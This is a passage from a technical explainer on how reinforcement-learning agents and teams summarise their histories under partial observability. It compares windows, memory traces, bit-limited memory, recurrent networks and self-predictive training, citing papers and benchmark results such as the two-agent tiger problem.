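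- **Separate parts.** Each agent has its own part of the state, with its own observations and its own share of the reward.

For teams of these kinds, with informative observations and suitable sharing, they prove that a planner can come within any chosen distance of the best possible reward in quasi-polynomial time. They extend the result to learners without a model. The tiger problem with a one-step delay belongs to none of the three kinds, because either agent can make the tiger move, neither hears the other's newest sound, and both depend on the same tiger. A planner can still solve it, because there are only 81 pairs of prescriptions to try at each step.

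## Step five: choose the form and size of the summary

The limits on lost reward apply to a summary the designer has already chosen. Choosing one means deciding what the agent should store and how much room it gets. Mao and colleagues tried a window of recent steps, a set of principal components, and the hidden state of a recurrent neural network. Another option is a small machine with a fixed list of memory states, such as the tiger agent's counter.

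| Summary | What it keeps | How it updates | Results on lost reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Window | The last few observations and actions | Drops the oldest step and adds the newest | Near-optimal for one agent under certain conditions, largely open for teams |
| Finite memory states | Whatever the update rule preserves | A rule from the old memory state, the action and the observation to a new memory state | For one agent, a minimum loss for a given number of states |
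| Principal components | The directions in which past histories varied most | A formula fitted to data in advance | Mao and colleagues give none |
| Recurrent network | Whatever training has led it to keep | A trained network combines the old vector with the newest step | A limit that depends on unknown errors |

### What each form throws away

A window drops everything older than its length. *Refined Bounds on Near Optimality Finite Window Policies in POMDPs* (2024) describes earlier work in which a single agent treats its window as if it were the state and learns by *Q-learning*, a trial-and-error method that estimates the value of each action. The estimates converge, and the resulting policy is near-optimal if the system has *filter stability*, meaning that the influence of the initial belief fades over time, so two observers who start with different beliefs nearly agree after seeing the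 same things. For teams, Mao and colleagues note that the effect of cutting off the history is still generally an open question.

The window also has to include the agent's actions because, as *Finite Memory Belief Approximation for Optimal Control* (2026) points out, observations alone are not enough to reconstruct the belief. In the two-agent tiger problem, for example, hearing the same sound twice gives an agent no extra information if it opened a door in between.

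Principal component analysis describes each history by a few numbers, its positions along the directions in which the data vary most. Mao and colleagues fit it to randomly generated histories. They point out that high variance is generally not the same as predictive value. In the tiger problem, an agent needs the number of sounds heard on the left minus the number heard on the right. But if every sequence of sounds is equally likely in the data, this difference varies no more than any other combination of the sounds on the same scale, so the method does not favor keeping it.

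A recurrent network processes the history one step at a time. Mao and colleagues use a common type called an LSTM and take its hidden state, a list of ten numbers, as the embedding. An LSTM also carries a second list of the same length, the cell state, which the policy does not use. Updating the embedding requires the cell state as well as the previous embedding, so the agent must store twice as many numbers as the embedding contains.

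### A maze that needs a counter

Mao and colleagues give an example in which a short window does badly. Two agents start in cells 1 and 23 of a maze and have to meet in cell 12 as soon as possible. Each can move one step in any of four directions, and an agent that walks into a wall stays where it is. Every cell gives the same observation, so an agent can only work out its position from its own moves. The best plan is for both agents to go right seven times, then for one to turn down and the other up.

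Suppose the first agent remembers only a window of its last four moves. It reaches cell 5 after four moves to the right, and its window contains the same four moves in cells 6, 7 and 8, so it cannot tell these cells apart. If it always goes right, it gets stuck in cell 8. If it sometimes goes down, it wastes time walking into walls in cells 5, 6 and 7. A counter of moves to the right solves the problem with eight values, from 0 to 7. A window of four moves has 4^4 = 256 possible values but doesn't record the total number of moves to the right.

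Mao and colleagues conclude that agents with a finite memory earn little here, which is a little too strong. The window records the agent's own moves, so the agent can use a move as a marker. If there is also a wall above cell 5, the agent can bump into it once and then continue right. When the bump is exactly four moves back, the agent is in cell 8 and can turn, having lost one step. In a longer corridor, it would need more of these extra moves.

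An agent in this maze could also manage by remembering only the step number, because it can turn on its eighth move.

### Few numbers can hold a long history

A summary with a fixed number of coordinates does not necessarily hold a fixed amount of information, as the decimal that encoded ten sounds showed. Eberhard, Muehlebach and Vernade (2025), in *Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning with Memory Traces*, study a more practical example. Their *memory trace* is a running average of the observations:

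new trace = λ × old trace + (1 − λ) × new observation,

where λ is between 0 and 1 and each possible observation has its own coordinate. They prove that if λ is a fraction of two whole numbers, no two different finite histories have the same trace. The trace therefore preserves the whole history, however long, in as many numbers as there are possible observations.

The condition on λ shows how fragile this is. If λ is the irrational number (√5 − 1)/2, about 0.618, then "right, right, left" and "left, left, right" have the same trace, although they point to opposite doors in the tiger problem. Replacing λ with a nearby fraction makes the two traces differ, but only slightly.

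Old information is also hard to read from a trace. In the corridor with the red or blue light, if the agent sees 20 blank walls before it has to press a button, the "red" and "blue" traces are only 0.0000007 apart with λ = 0.5. A value function that differs by 1 between them needs a slope of about 1.5 million. This slope is the sensitivity in the limits on lost reward. With λ = 0.9, the traces are 0.017 apart and a slope of 58 is enough.

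A window would need 21 observations to reach back to the light. With three possible observations, there are 3^21, or about 10 billion, such windows, and a learner that treats each one separately needs a vast amount of data. Eberhard and colleagues prove that traces with λ below 1/2 don't reduce the amount of data needed compared with windows. With a larger λ, traces can need far less data, as in a corridor of this kind. These proofs cover a single agent that estimates the value of a fixed policy. In experiments where the agent also improved its policy, it could handle considerably longer corridors with traces than with windows.

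### What a bit of memory is worth

Counting memory in bits avoids the ambiguity about coordinates, since B bits can distinguish at most 2^B situations. Kutay, Eryilmaz and Shroff (2026), in *Finite-Memory Control of POMDPs*, study how much reward a single agent must lose if it has only B bits of memory. The agent also sees its current observation, which doesn't count toward the B bits. The single tiger agent that opens a door when its count reaches 2 or −2 therefore needs to store only −1, 0 or 1 between sounds, so two bits are enough.

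Their argument looks for situations that call for different actions. Suppose that at step t the agent may be in one of N such situations, and any action but the right one loses at least η. If the memory and the current observation do not reveal which situation it is, the agent will sometimes choose wrongly. The expected loss is at least

γ^t × η × P × (H − I − 1) / log₂ N,

or zero if the last factor is negative. γ is the discount factor and P is the probability that such a situation arises. H is how uncertain the agent would be about the situation from its current observation alone, in bits, and I is how many of those bits its memory supplies.

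In one example with an exact answer, a target starts at a random position on a circle of K positions and moves a few places at random at each step. The agent earns 1 whenever it names the current position. It sees the position at the first step. At each later step, it sees the position with probability q and otherwise sees only how far the target just moved. An agent that remembers the previous position can add the movement and always be right.

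With B bits, the agent can have at most 2^B different guesses for any given movement, so it is right for at most 2^B of the K equally likely positions. It faces this problem with probability 1 − q at every step after the first, and those steps have a total discounted weight of γ/(1 − γ). The smallest possible loss is therefore

γ(1 − q)/(1 − γ) × (1 − 2^B/K),

as long as 2^B divides K. An agent can achieve this by remembering the remainder when the position is divided by 2^B, which it can update exactly from the movement. With K = 16, q = 0.2 and γ = 0.9:

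| Bits | Chance of a correct guess after seeing only a movement | Reward lost | Reward earned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/16 | 6.75 | 3.25 |
| 1 | 1/8 | 6.3 | 3.7 |
| 2 | 1/4 | 5.4 | 4.6 |
| 3 | 1/2 | 3.6 | 6.4 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 10 |

The first bit is worth 0.45 and the fourth is worth 3.6, so a designer who stops at three bits gives up half of what memory could add. The general formula is much weaker than this calculation. With two bits, H is 4 and I is at most 2, so the formula shows only that the chance of a mistake is at least 25%, while the true figure is 75%.

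One form of summary can work better than another of the same size. In a second example, an agent has to guess a hidden label, 0 or 1, from noisy readings that are right more often than wrong. Occasionally a new label replaces the old one, and the agent can see how long ago this last happened. Kutay and colleagues prove that counting the 1s since the last replacement is optimal, and that a window with the same number of bits is not. With three bits, a window agent sees the current reading and the three before it, so it can't distinguish 0000001 from 1110001. The first sequence contains one 1 and the second contains four, so the best guess is 0 for the first and 1 for the second.

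Another proposed design, RECAP, stores the index of a belief from a short list of representative beliefs. When an observation arrives, the agent uses it to correct the stored belief, acts on the result, predicts the next belief and stores the index of a nearby one on the list. RECAP chooses the list so that its beliefs are close to those that arise, track them well over time, and lead to actions that lose little reward. It needs a model of the system.

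Among methods using the same number of bits, RECAP was best or joint best on nine of 11 single-agent test problems and second on the other two. On the 4x4 problem, it scored 3.71 with four bits, while a planner using the full belief scored 3.73. A window scored 0.61, and a list chosen only to be close to the beliefs that arise scored 0.54. A summary can therefore be close to the full belief on average and still lose the distinctions that matter for choosing an action.

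### Skipping prediction altogether

If prediction is only a means to good decisions, a designer can leave it out and search directly for a good policy. Sinha and Mahajan (2024), in *Agent-state based policies in POMDPs*, describe this approach for a single agent. An *agent state* is any memory that the agent updates using the memory's previous value, the agent's action and the new observation. Windows of recent history, counters and beliefs all qualify, and they need not predict rewards or observations. If the agent state is also an information state, relying on it does not reduce the best achievable performance. Otherwise, the designer looks for the best policy that the given memory allows.

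With an information state, at least one of the best policies for an endless game is a fixed rule from summaries to actions. With other kinds of memory, the agent may do better by changing its rule over time. In one of Sinha and Mahajan's examples, an agent walks along a row of cells, and in each cell one of two actions is right. The right action earns 1 and moves the agent forward, while the wrong one loses 1 and sends it back to the start. The agent sees only the cell's colour, which is one of two. With a discount factor of 0.9, the best fixed rule from colours to actions is worth about 4.0. A policy that chooses each action by step number is worth 10, because the right sequence is known in advance.

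Choosing actions at random can also help. In another example, the agent has no observations or memory, and the best fixed rule is to take one of the two actions with probability about 0.39.

Sinha and Mahajan explain that with such a memory, a single agent's problem is itself one of decentralized control. An agent that forgets does not know everything it knew earlier, much as a teammate would not. They describe two ways to solve it, both of which require a model:

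- **The designer's approach.** A planner tracks the joint probabilities of the hidden state and the agent's memory, and chooses a rule from memory to actions for each step. This is the coordinator's problem with no common information. Dynamic programming finds the best policy that may change over time, and that policy does not need to randomize.
- **Policy search.** The hidden state and the memory together form a Markov chain under any fixed rule, so a planner can calculate the rule's value and improve it by small adjustments. This leads to a rule that no small adjustment can improve, which may not be the best one.

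The capped counter in the tiger problem shows why a designer might prefer this approach. The counter's worst-case error is so large that any bound based on prediction is useless, but a search over policies can still find the rule that uses the counter well. The search does not measure how much more reward a better memory would have earned, whereas an approximate information state comes with a bound on that loss.

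### Direct search for a team

Sinha, Geist and Mahajan (2026), in *Risk-seeking conservative policy iteration with agent-state based policies for Dec-POMDPs*, apply direct search to teams. Each agent has a few memory states and a rule that, at each step, uses the current observation and memory state to choose an action and the next memory state. The planner improves one agent's rule at a time while holding the others fixed, much as Nair and colleagues did.

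Improving one agent at a time can leave the team with a poor joint policy that neither agent can improve alone, like the two tiger agents that blindly open the same door. In an example from Sinha and colleagues, two agents each choose A or B. The team earns 2 if both choose A, 6 if both choose B, and −10 if they differ. Suppose each starts by choosing A with probability 0.9. For the first agent, A is worth 0.9 × 2 − 0.1 × 10 = 0.8 and B is worth −8.4, so it settles on A. The second agent then does the same, and the team keeps earning 2 instead of 6.

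To escape this, the planner starts with an optimistic measure, (1/λ) log E[exp(λ × reward)], which gives more weight to high rewards than the average does. This λ is unrelated to the one in the memory trace. With λ = 1, the first agent values A at about 1.9 and B at about 3.7, so it chooses B, and its partner follows. The planner then lowers λ to zero, which restores the ordinary average.

The method also mixes each improved rule with the old one, so that no action disappears from the plan too early. In a ten-step tiger game, the agents scored 13.76 with both mixing and optimism, and 8.42 with mixing alone. Without mixing, they ended up listening at every step and scored −20.

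Sinha and colleagues prove that, for a fixed λ, no update worsens the plan under the measure in use, and that the plan's value converges. The running time is polynomial in the sizes of the sets of states, observations, actions and memory states. In the final plan, no agent can gain by changing its rule at a single step. But useful memory requires changes at two steps, because an agent gains nothing by storing a fact that its later rule ignores, or by reading a memory that holds nothing useful. A plan that never uses memory can therefore satisfy the guarantee.

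They tested the method on standard problems, tuned its settings for each one, and report the best of five random starts. These are the total rewards in the two-agent tiger problem:

| Memory states per agent | 20 steps | 50 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no memory) | −31.77 | −80.90 | −123.01 |
| 2 | 27.63 | 54.11 | 120.30 |
| 3 | 31.58 | 71.64 | 145.14 |
| 4 | 30.69 | 69.71 | 152.04 |
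| Best earlier planner, based on histories | 29.12 | 81.03 | 170.91 |

Three memory states were enough to beat the earlier planners over 20 steps, though not over 50 or 100. Adding a fourth state sometimes lowered the score. Since the agents could have ignored the extra state, the search must have stopped at a worse plan.

Memory made little difference in two larger problems. In a box-pushing problem, agents with no memory earned 2,229 over 100 steps, compared with 2,421 for agents with four memory states. In a Mars rover problem, agents with no memory earned 252.63, while the best earlier planner earned 249.92. A good score on problems like these is weak evidence that a summary works, because an agent can do nearly as well without one.

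### Letting the length vary

The right amount of history may change during a game. In *Adaptive Context Length Optimization with Low-Frequency Truncation for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Duan, Yu and colleagues (2025) train an extra, central agent to choose how much history the others read at each step. This agent reads a filtered history. A Fourier transform rewrites the history as a sum of slow and fast waves, and the filter keeps the slow ones. This preserves totals, such as the number of sounds from the left, but blurs the order of events.

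Duan and colleagues found that the adaptive method beat fixed history lengths of 8, 16, 32 and 64 steps in two simulated football tasks. The longest fixed length was not the best in either task, and they suggest that a long history adds noise. The paper is inconsistent about which fixed length was best. One passage gives 16 steps for the first task and 8 for the second, and another gives 32 and 16.

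In the main version, the central agent reads every agent's history, which a decentralized team cannot do while it acts. Duan and colleagues therefore also tested a version in which each agent uses only its own history. On three StarCraft battles, it scored 78.9, 52.7 and 77.9, compared with 76.1, 48.1 and 74.3 for the best alternative. These leads are about as large as the spread in the results, or smaller, so the evidence for the decentralized version is modest.

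### Many agents with long memories

A planner can simplify the problem for a very large team by treating the team as infinite. Bayraktar and Kara (2026), in *Mean-Field Control with a Common Hidden State under Decentralized Observations*, study agents that each get a private, noisy view of the same hidden state. The agents' actions affect the state and the costs only through the fraction of agents taking each action. In an infinite team, every agent can follow the same randomized policy without loss of optimality, so the planner needs to find only one.

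They prove that the best achievable cost of a team of N agents differs from that of the infinite team by at most an amount proportional to 1/√N. Quadrupling the number of agents therefore halves this bound. If a finite team uses the infinite team's policy, its cost exceeds its best achievable cost by at most twice the bound.

The limit grows exponentially with the length of the agents' memory. In the theorem, each agent remembers everything, so memory length is the same as the number of steps played. The limit for each step is larger than the one before by a factor that approaches

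1 + K_O K_f / (1 − K_f).

K_f measures how strongly the next state depends on the current state and the agents' actions, and K_O measures how strongly the observations depend on the state. If K_f is 0.5 and K_O is 1, the factor is 2. Each extra step then requires about four times as many agents to keep the same limit.

The growth comes from how the proof treats memory. A small difference between the finite and infinite teams changes what the agents observe. Agents that remember those observations act on them at every later step, which makes the difference larger. A shorter memory might stop this growth, but Bayraktar and Kara leave policies that use only part of the history to future work.

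## Step six: train the summary to predict

A recurrent network can summarize an agent's past in ten numbers, and its training determines what that summary keeps. Subramanian and colleagues train it to reduce the two errors that define an approximate information state, the error in predicting reward and the error in predicting what comes next. This training requires no model of the system because the agent can compare each prediction with what happens.

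### The training loop

Their method, for a single agent, has four parts. A recurrent network updates the summary from the latest action and observation. Two more networks read the summary and an action, and one estimates the reward while the other predicts the next observation. A policy network reads the summary and chooses the action. Training repeats these steps:

1. Run an episode with the current networks and record the actions, observations and rewards.
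2. Pass the record through the recurrent network, which produces a summary for every step.
3. At each step, predict the reward and the next observation, and compare both with the record.
4. Combine the errors into one loss, the average over all steps of λ × (reward error)² + (1 − λ) × (prediction error)².
5. Adjust the recurrent network and the two predictors slightly, in the direction that lowers the loss.
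6. Adjust the policy by a smaller amount, in the direction that raises the total reward.

The designer chooses λ, a weight between 0 and 1, and has to account for the different scales of the two errors in the loss. In the tiger problem, a reward estimate can be off by as much as 110, which is 12,100 when squared, while the squared distance between two lists of probabilities is never more than 2. With λ = 0.5, reward error would make up almost all of the loss.

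The policy changes more slowly than the summary so that the predictors can adjust to each new policy. Every change of policy changes which histories the agent sees, and predictors trained on the old histories may be wrong about the new ones. Subramanian and colleagues therefore require the ratio of the policy's step size to the summary's to shrink towards zero. For example, in round k the summary could use a step of 1/k^0.6 and the policy a step of 1/k. The policy's step is then about 6% of the summary's after 1,000 rounds and 1% after 100,000. If the agent also learns a value function, the step size for that function goes between the other two.

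Under standard technical conditions, this procedure converges to a point where no small adjustment improves the result. That point may not be the best one, and the sizes of ε and δ there depend on what the networks learned.

### Two substitutes for the distance

The reward half of the loss is easy to compute, since it compares two numbers. The prediction half should compare the learner's predicted distribution with the true one, but the learner sees only one sample from the true distribution at a time, the observation that occurred. Estimating total variation or Wasserstein distance from such samples means solving a linear program at every training step. Subramanian and colleagues instead use one of two losses that require less computation.

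The first is *cross-entropy*, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gave to what happened. Suppose the single tiger agent has heard two sounds from the left. The next sound will come from the left with probability 0.829, but the agent's network predicts 0.7. The loss is 0.357 if the sound comes from the left and 1.204 if it comes from the right, for an average of 0.502. Predicting 0.829 would give an average loss of 0.458, the lowest possible.

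The excess of 0.044 is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence* between the two distributions, and a standard inequality turns it into a limit on total variation. Here the limit is 0.148, and the true total variation is 0.129. Lowering the cross-entropy therefore lowers a ceiling on the prediction error. The same ceiling works for Wasserstein distance, multiplied by the largest distance between any two outcomes. (Subramanian and colleagues print the loss without its minus sign. Minimizing it as printed would teach the network to give low probabilities to whatever happened.)

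Even the perfect predictor has a loss of 0.458, because the next sound is random. Its reward loss is also above zero. If the agent opens the right-hand door after one sound from the left, the correct estimate is −6.5, but the reward is always either 10 or −100, so the squared error averages 1,543. A designer cannot determine ε and δ from the training loss, since most of it may be noise that no summary could remove.

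The second substitute is maximum mean discrepancy with squared distances. If M is the average of the predicted distribution and X is the outcome that occurred, the loss is

M·M − 2 M·X,

which is the squared distance between M and X without a term that the prediction cannot affect. Its average is lowest when M equals the true average outcome, and nothing else about the predicted distribution enters the formula.

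This weakness matters only for continuous outcomes, since a discrete outcome can have a coordinate for each possible value. In their grid-world tests, Subramanian and colleagues first compressed each view into a short list of numbers, using a network trained on random play, and then predicted only the average of the next list. They report that this worked reasonably well because moves in those worlds are deterministic and only the starting layout is random. They warn that it may fail where observations are random, and suggest using plain distances instead of squared ones in those cases. Even in a grid world, an agent about to open a door for the first time does not know what is behind it, so its prediction is an average of the possible rooms.

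### Next observation or next summary

The agent can learn to predict either its next observation or its next summary. Predicting observations wastes capacity on irrelevant details, as with the robot and its television. Subramanian and colleagues suggest predicting the next summary when observations are large and the next observation when rewards are rare.

Ni, Eysenbach and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging State and History Representations*, tested this choice with the learning algorithm held fixed. They compared agents that learned only the value of each action with agents that also predicted the next summary or the next observation. In one set of tests, simulated robots received 16 to 256 extra numbers of pure noise with every observation. As the noise grew, the agents that predicted observations deteriorated much faster than those that predicted summaries. But the agents that predicted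 nothing did worse than both, so even predicting observations that were partly noise taught the network something that the rewards alone did not.

The other tests used 20 grid-world tasks in which the agent sees only part of the grid and receives a reward only when it finishes. Predicting observations worked best, followed by predicting summaries, then predicting nothing. Observations in these tasks contain little irrelevant information, and they give the network something to learn from at every step, long before the first reward. Both results fit the earlier advice.

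### Why a summary can predict itself by going blank

The network that must predict the next summary also produces it. It can therefore predict perfectly by producing the same summary after every history, but that summary contains no information about the history. Researchers call this failure *collapse*.

Training can drift towards collapse without making the summary fully blank. Suppose the summary is the tiger agent's count of lefts minus rights, now at 0. After the next sound it will be 1 or −1 with equal odds, so the best single prediction is 0, with an average squared error of 1. A better predictor can't reduce this error, but if training can also move the targets, it can pull the summaries for "one left" and "one right" closer together. Halving the gap cuts the loss to a quarter, but as the gap shrinks, the agent loses a distinction it needs. Ni and colleagues prove that the squared-error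 loss equals the ideal loss when outcomes are certain, and otherwise exceeds it by the spread of the next summaries.

The usual safeguard is a *stop-gradient*, which means that training treats the target as fixed and adjusts only the prediction. The target can come from the current network or from a slowly updated copy. Tang, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Self-Predictive Learning for Reinforcement Learning*, gave the first theory of why this works. They studied a linear summary of a visible state under a fixed policy and found that two conditions together prevent collapse. Training must hold the target fixed, and the predictor must learn so much faster than the summary that it is always the best predictor for the current summary. The columns of numbers that define the summary then rotate together, keeping their lengths and the angles between them, so columns that start out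 different never become the same. In 100 small random problems, removing either condition caused the columns to begin merging.

Ni and colleagues extended the proof to agents that choose actions, see only part of the state, and summarize the last few steps linearly. They caution that the proof may not hold for other networks. In their robot tests, which used nonlinear networks and summaries of 50 numbers, letting training move the target reduced the number of independent directions in which the summaries varied, and the agents earned less reward. On the grid-world tasks, only targets from the slowly updated copy preserved that number. It fell somewhat when the targets came from the current network with a stop-gradient, a difference that the theory does not predict.

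### Variety is not the same as relevance

A summary can avoid collapse and still omit the facts that matter. *Predictive Closure* (Levy, Lidayan and Goldberg, 2026) studies *joint-embedding predictive architectures*, which predict their own next summary and prevent collapse with a penalty that spreads the summaries out. It proves that, among the sets of features that fit in the summary, ideal training keeps the one whose current values carry the most information about its own next values.

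Levy and colleagues give the example of a traffic light that changes at random. Storing its colour increases the network's prediction error, because the network cannot predict the next colour. But the colour helps to predict whether a waiting cyclist will ride or stop, so a summary that includes the cyclist may also include the light. If nothing else in the summary depends on the light, the network does better without it. They point to an experiment by Pendharkar (2026) in which a random visual cue determined which action would earn a reward. The training loss did not include the reward, and the cue could barely be recovered from the summary.

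Adding a loss for one feature also changes which other features the summary keeps. Levy and colleagues trained a network on sequences of images to reconstruct one image as well as predict its own summary. This strengthened the features that helped predict that image and weakened those that competed for space. A reward loss should likewise preserve both the information that determines the current reward and the information that helps predict later rewards.

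Yu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Why and How Auxiliary Tasks Improve JEPA Representations*, prove a version of this for problems where outcomes are certain and the agent sees the whole state. Suppose a network predicts both the reward and its own next summary without error. Two observations that share a summary must then have the same reward, and the same action must lead from both to a shared next summary. The same holds at every later step, so no sequence of actions would ever reveal a difference in reward between them.

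The test used pictures of zero to eight objects. The agent could add or remove one object at a time and earned a reward only at one particular count.

| Losses used in training | How the network grouped the pictures |
|---|---|
| Next summary only | One group, a complete collapse |
| Reward only | Three rough groups: 0–2, 3–5 and 6–8 objects |
| Both | Nine groups, one for each count |

The reward has only two values, yet the network separated all nine counts, because each count is a different number of steps from the rewarded one or lies in a different direction. The network also discarded the objects' shapes, colours and positions. The theorem does not guarantee that it will discard them, since it rules out only harmful merging. During training the groups sometimes spread out into large blobs, and the published pictures show them at their tightest.

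An agent may not need a separate reward loss if it already learns values. Ni and colleagues prove that if a summary gives the correct value of every action and predicts the next summary, it also determines the expected reward, which is the action's value minus the discounted value of what follows. In the three-step tiger game, listening at the second step is worth 3.7 and the average value afterwards is 4.7, so the reward for listening must be −1. On their grid-world tasks, letting the value loss shape the summary worked as well as or better than training the summary on rewards and predictions alone and then freezing it for the value learner. Kenneweg, Kenneweg and Hammer (2025), in *JEPA for RL*, also let the reinforcement learning loss adjust the network that produces the summary, which prevented collapse.

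### Predicting the answers to questions

If a designer knows what a summary is for, they can choose more useful targets than raw observations. In *Descriptive History Representations*, Tennenholtz, Jeong and colleagues (2025) train a summary to answer questions about the past and the future. They prove that if a set of questions is sufficient for some purpose, any summary that answers them as well as the full history does is also sufficient for that purpose. The belief is a special case in which the questions are how likely each hidden state is.

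They applied this to language models that recommend films or clothes. One model reads a user's last ten interactions and writes a profile of up to 256 tokens, or a couple of hundred words. A second model uses only the profile to answer questions about which of two items the user later rated higher, and a third uses the profile to recommend an item. The questions come from data that the models have not seen. For the shopping data, the second model also has to write the review the user would have written.

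Training rewards the recommender for the user's actual rating and the answering model for answers that another network cannot tell from the real ones. The writer's reward is a weighted mix of the two. The table compares each model before and after this training, on pairs of unseen items and on recommendations scored from 0 to 1:

| Data | Model | Correct pairs, before | Correct pairs, after | Recommendation score, before | Recommendation score, after |
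|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Gemma V3 4B | 34% | 71% | 0.54 | 0.83 |
| Amazon | Gemma V3 12B | 67% | 75% | 0.78 | 0.84 |
| Amazon | Gemini 1.5 Flash | 69% | 74% | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| MovieLens | Gemma V3 4B | 37% | 74% | 0.61 | 0.79 |
| MovieLens | Gemma V3 12B | 58% | 84% | 0.64 | 0.93 |
| MovieLens | Gemini 1.5 Flash | 62% | 82% | 0.68 | 0.92 |

The smallest model's gains probably overstate the improvement in its profiles. Guessing would get about half the pairs right, so a score of 34% suggests that the untrained model often failed to answer in the required format. All three roles also share one set of weights, so higher scores can reflect both better profiles and better use of them. To test the profiles separately, people who saw only a profile tried to predict the user's preferences. The trained model's profiles beat the untrained model's in 53% to 66% of comparisons, depending on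 the model and the data.

A written summary can describe a record accurately and still be a poor basis for decisions. Training the 12-billion-parameter model raised the share of correct predictions from 58% to 84%, but hardly changed how well its film profiles matched the users' histories. An AI judge rated that match at 4.66 out of 5 before training and 4.62 after.

The profiles are not perfect summaries. Recommendation scores fell when histories exceeded about ten interactions, whereas an ideal profile writer would not do worse with more evidence about a user. The main comparisons also omit a recommender that reads the full history, so they do not show how much information the profiles lose. Results depended heavily on the choice of distance between real and predicted answers. On the shopping data, the small model reached 71% with total variation but only 40% with Kullback–Leibler divergence.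 The method trains a second network to estimate the distance, so this result may not apply to ordinary cross-entropy.

### Training a team

In a team, each agent's summary has to work together with everyone else's, so nobody can train one in isolation. Kao and Subramanian propose a training scheme built around their all-seeing supervisor, with these networks:

| Network | What it reads | What trains it | In use after training? |
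|---|---|---|---|
| Common summary | Earlier prescriptions and common observations | Both predictors' errors | Yes |
| Private summary, one per agent | That agent's own actions and observations | The supervisor's prediction errors | Yes |
| Coordinator's predictor | The common summary and the prescriptions | Errors in the reward and the next common observation | No |
| Supervisor's predictor | All the summaries and all the actions | Errors in the reward and every agent's next observation | No |
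| Policies | The common summary for the coordinator; a private summary and a prescription for each agent | Total reward over a window of steps | Yes |

Training must be centralized because the supervisor's predictor needs every agent's summary as input and every agent's next observation to check its predictions. After training, the team discards both predictors, and each agent runs the remaining networks on the information it has.

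Kao and Subramanian describe this scheme without testing it, and they leave its details to future work. One open detail is how a network, which can only output numbers, should represent a prescription, which is a rule. If an agent's summary has five possible values and there are three actions, a table of 15 probabilities is enough. If the summary is a list of continuous numbers, no such table is possible, so the coordinator has to output a code that each agent's policy network learns to interpret.

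A second gap comes from the condition missing from the paper's limit on lost reward. In the coin game, the supervisor can predict the reward perfectly from the summary of the agent that sees the coin, so its prediction errors don't train the other agent's network to store its own noisy reading. The reward signal doesn't either, because it trains only the policies. An extra loss could supply the missing condition by training each agent's summary to predict the others.

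Kao and Subramanian mention a similar consistency condition for agents that learn without a supervisor. Each agent would then have to predict from its own summary alone. Kao and Subramanian think this would probably require the agents to communicate or send each other their network parameters.

### Why the summaries must keep learning

Some of the supervisor's targets stay the same when the policies change. Given everyone's full record and actions, the probabilities of the next observations depend only on the environment, so Kao and Subramanian look for summaries that do not depend on the policies. But when a summary merges several histories, its predictions average over them, and that average depends on which histories the current policies produce.

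An agent's own predictions are even less stable, because they depend on its teammates' policies. After the tiger agent hears "left, right, left", the chance that the next sound comes from the left is 0.745 if its partner only listens, but 0.562 if its partner opens a door whenever its first two sounds agree. A network trained before the partner changed its policy would still output the old probability. A network that learns summaries from such predictions has to keep training for as long as any teammate is learning, and it has to learn faster than the policies change to stay accurate.

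### What trained the original embedding

Mao and colleagues define their embedding by how well it predicts, but they do not train it to predict. They feed the hidden state of an LSTM into a second network, a *deep Q-network*, which estimates the total future reward for each action. Training reduces the squared difference between each estimate and the sum of the reward received and the highest estimate for the next step. This is the only loss they name, and they use it to train both networks with the same default learning rate of 0.01. It has no term for how well the embedding predicts the current reward, the next observation or the next belief. In their notation the LSTM also outputs the compressed common belief, but no term in the loss compares that output with the correct probabilities.

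In Ni and colleagues' classification, training a network this way is meant to produce a summary that gives the right value of each action. If the values are correct, the summary is enough to act well, but it is not necessarily an information state. Until rewards arrive, the network also learns little from the value loss about what to remember.

Mao and colleagues describe their method as two stages, first embedding and then learning a policy. The stages use separate networks but share training signals, so ε and δ are small only if learning values happens to make them small.

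Mao and colleagues give all the agents the same network weights to limit the problems caused by agents learning at the same time. Each agent adds its own identity number to the input, so agents can still behave differently. Sharing weights requires either central training or a regular exchange of updates, although each agent still acts alone. It only partly solves the problem, because the agents also learn from stored experience, which includes data from their teammates' earlier policies.

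Mao and colleagues leave it to future work to design embeddings that explicitly reduce the compression error. The most direct way would be to add the reward and prediction losses to their value loss. Under Ni and colleagues' theorem, a single agent would need only one extra loss, for predicting the next summary. In a team, that loss would also have to cover what the teammates remember.

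## What the experiments found

Mao and colleagues trained their recurrent summary only to estimate values, so their scores measure how well a team can play with a fixed-size summary, but not how much it gains from training that summary to predict. Most of the evidence on prediction comes from later single-agent experiments.

### Ten numbers against a four-step window

Mao and colleagues compared the LSTM's ten-number hidden state with a window of the last four observations and actions and with four principal components. They fed each summary to a Q-network with one hidden layer of ten neurons.

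The agents trained on 40,000 games of ten steps. At first they chose 80% of their actions at random, and this share fell steadily to zero. The agents then used the same networks to play shorter games. To the researchers' surprise, this worked about as well as training separately for each length. Each score is an average over 10 runs of 2,000 test games each.

The benchmarks were the two-agent tiger problem, a box-pushing problem and Grid3x3corners, in which two agents on a nine-cell grid earn rewards for meeting in a corner. The table also includes two centralized methods for reference. FB-HSVI plans with the full model. oSARSA needs no model, but it learns for the whole team at once and solves an optimization problem at every step. Their scores come from the original publications, where runs stopped after 100,000 games or five hours.

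| Problem | Steps | Recurrent summary | Window | Principal components | oSARSA | FB-HSVI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid3x3corners | 6 | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.26 | 1.49 | 1.49 |
| Grid3x3corners | 10 | 3.47 | 3.25 | 1.30 | 4.69 | 4.68 |
| Tiger | 3 | 4.58 | 4.89 | 0.06 | 5.19 | 5.19 |
| Tiger | 5 | 1.46 | 2.02 | 0.65 | 6.99 | 7.02 |
| Tiger | 7 | 0.85 | 1.89 | 0.53 | 2.25 | 9.99 |
| Box pushing | 3 | 12.63 | 64.92 | 17.81 | 65.27 | 66.08 |
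| Box pushing | 7 | 106.76 | 143.53 | 34.23 | 155.21 | 156.42 |

The recurrent summary beat the window at all five game lengths on Grid3x3corners and lost to it at all five on each of the other two problems. Mao and colleagues attribute this to the grid games being longer and needing longer memories. But the recurrent summary's lead on the grid was only 0.01 to 0.22, and the paper doesn't report the spread across the 10 runs, so some of the lead may be chance.

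### Learning, not forgetting

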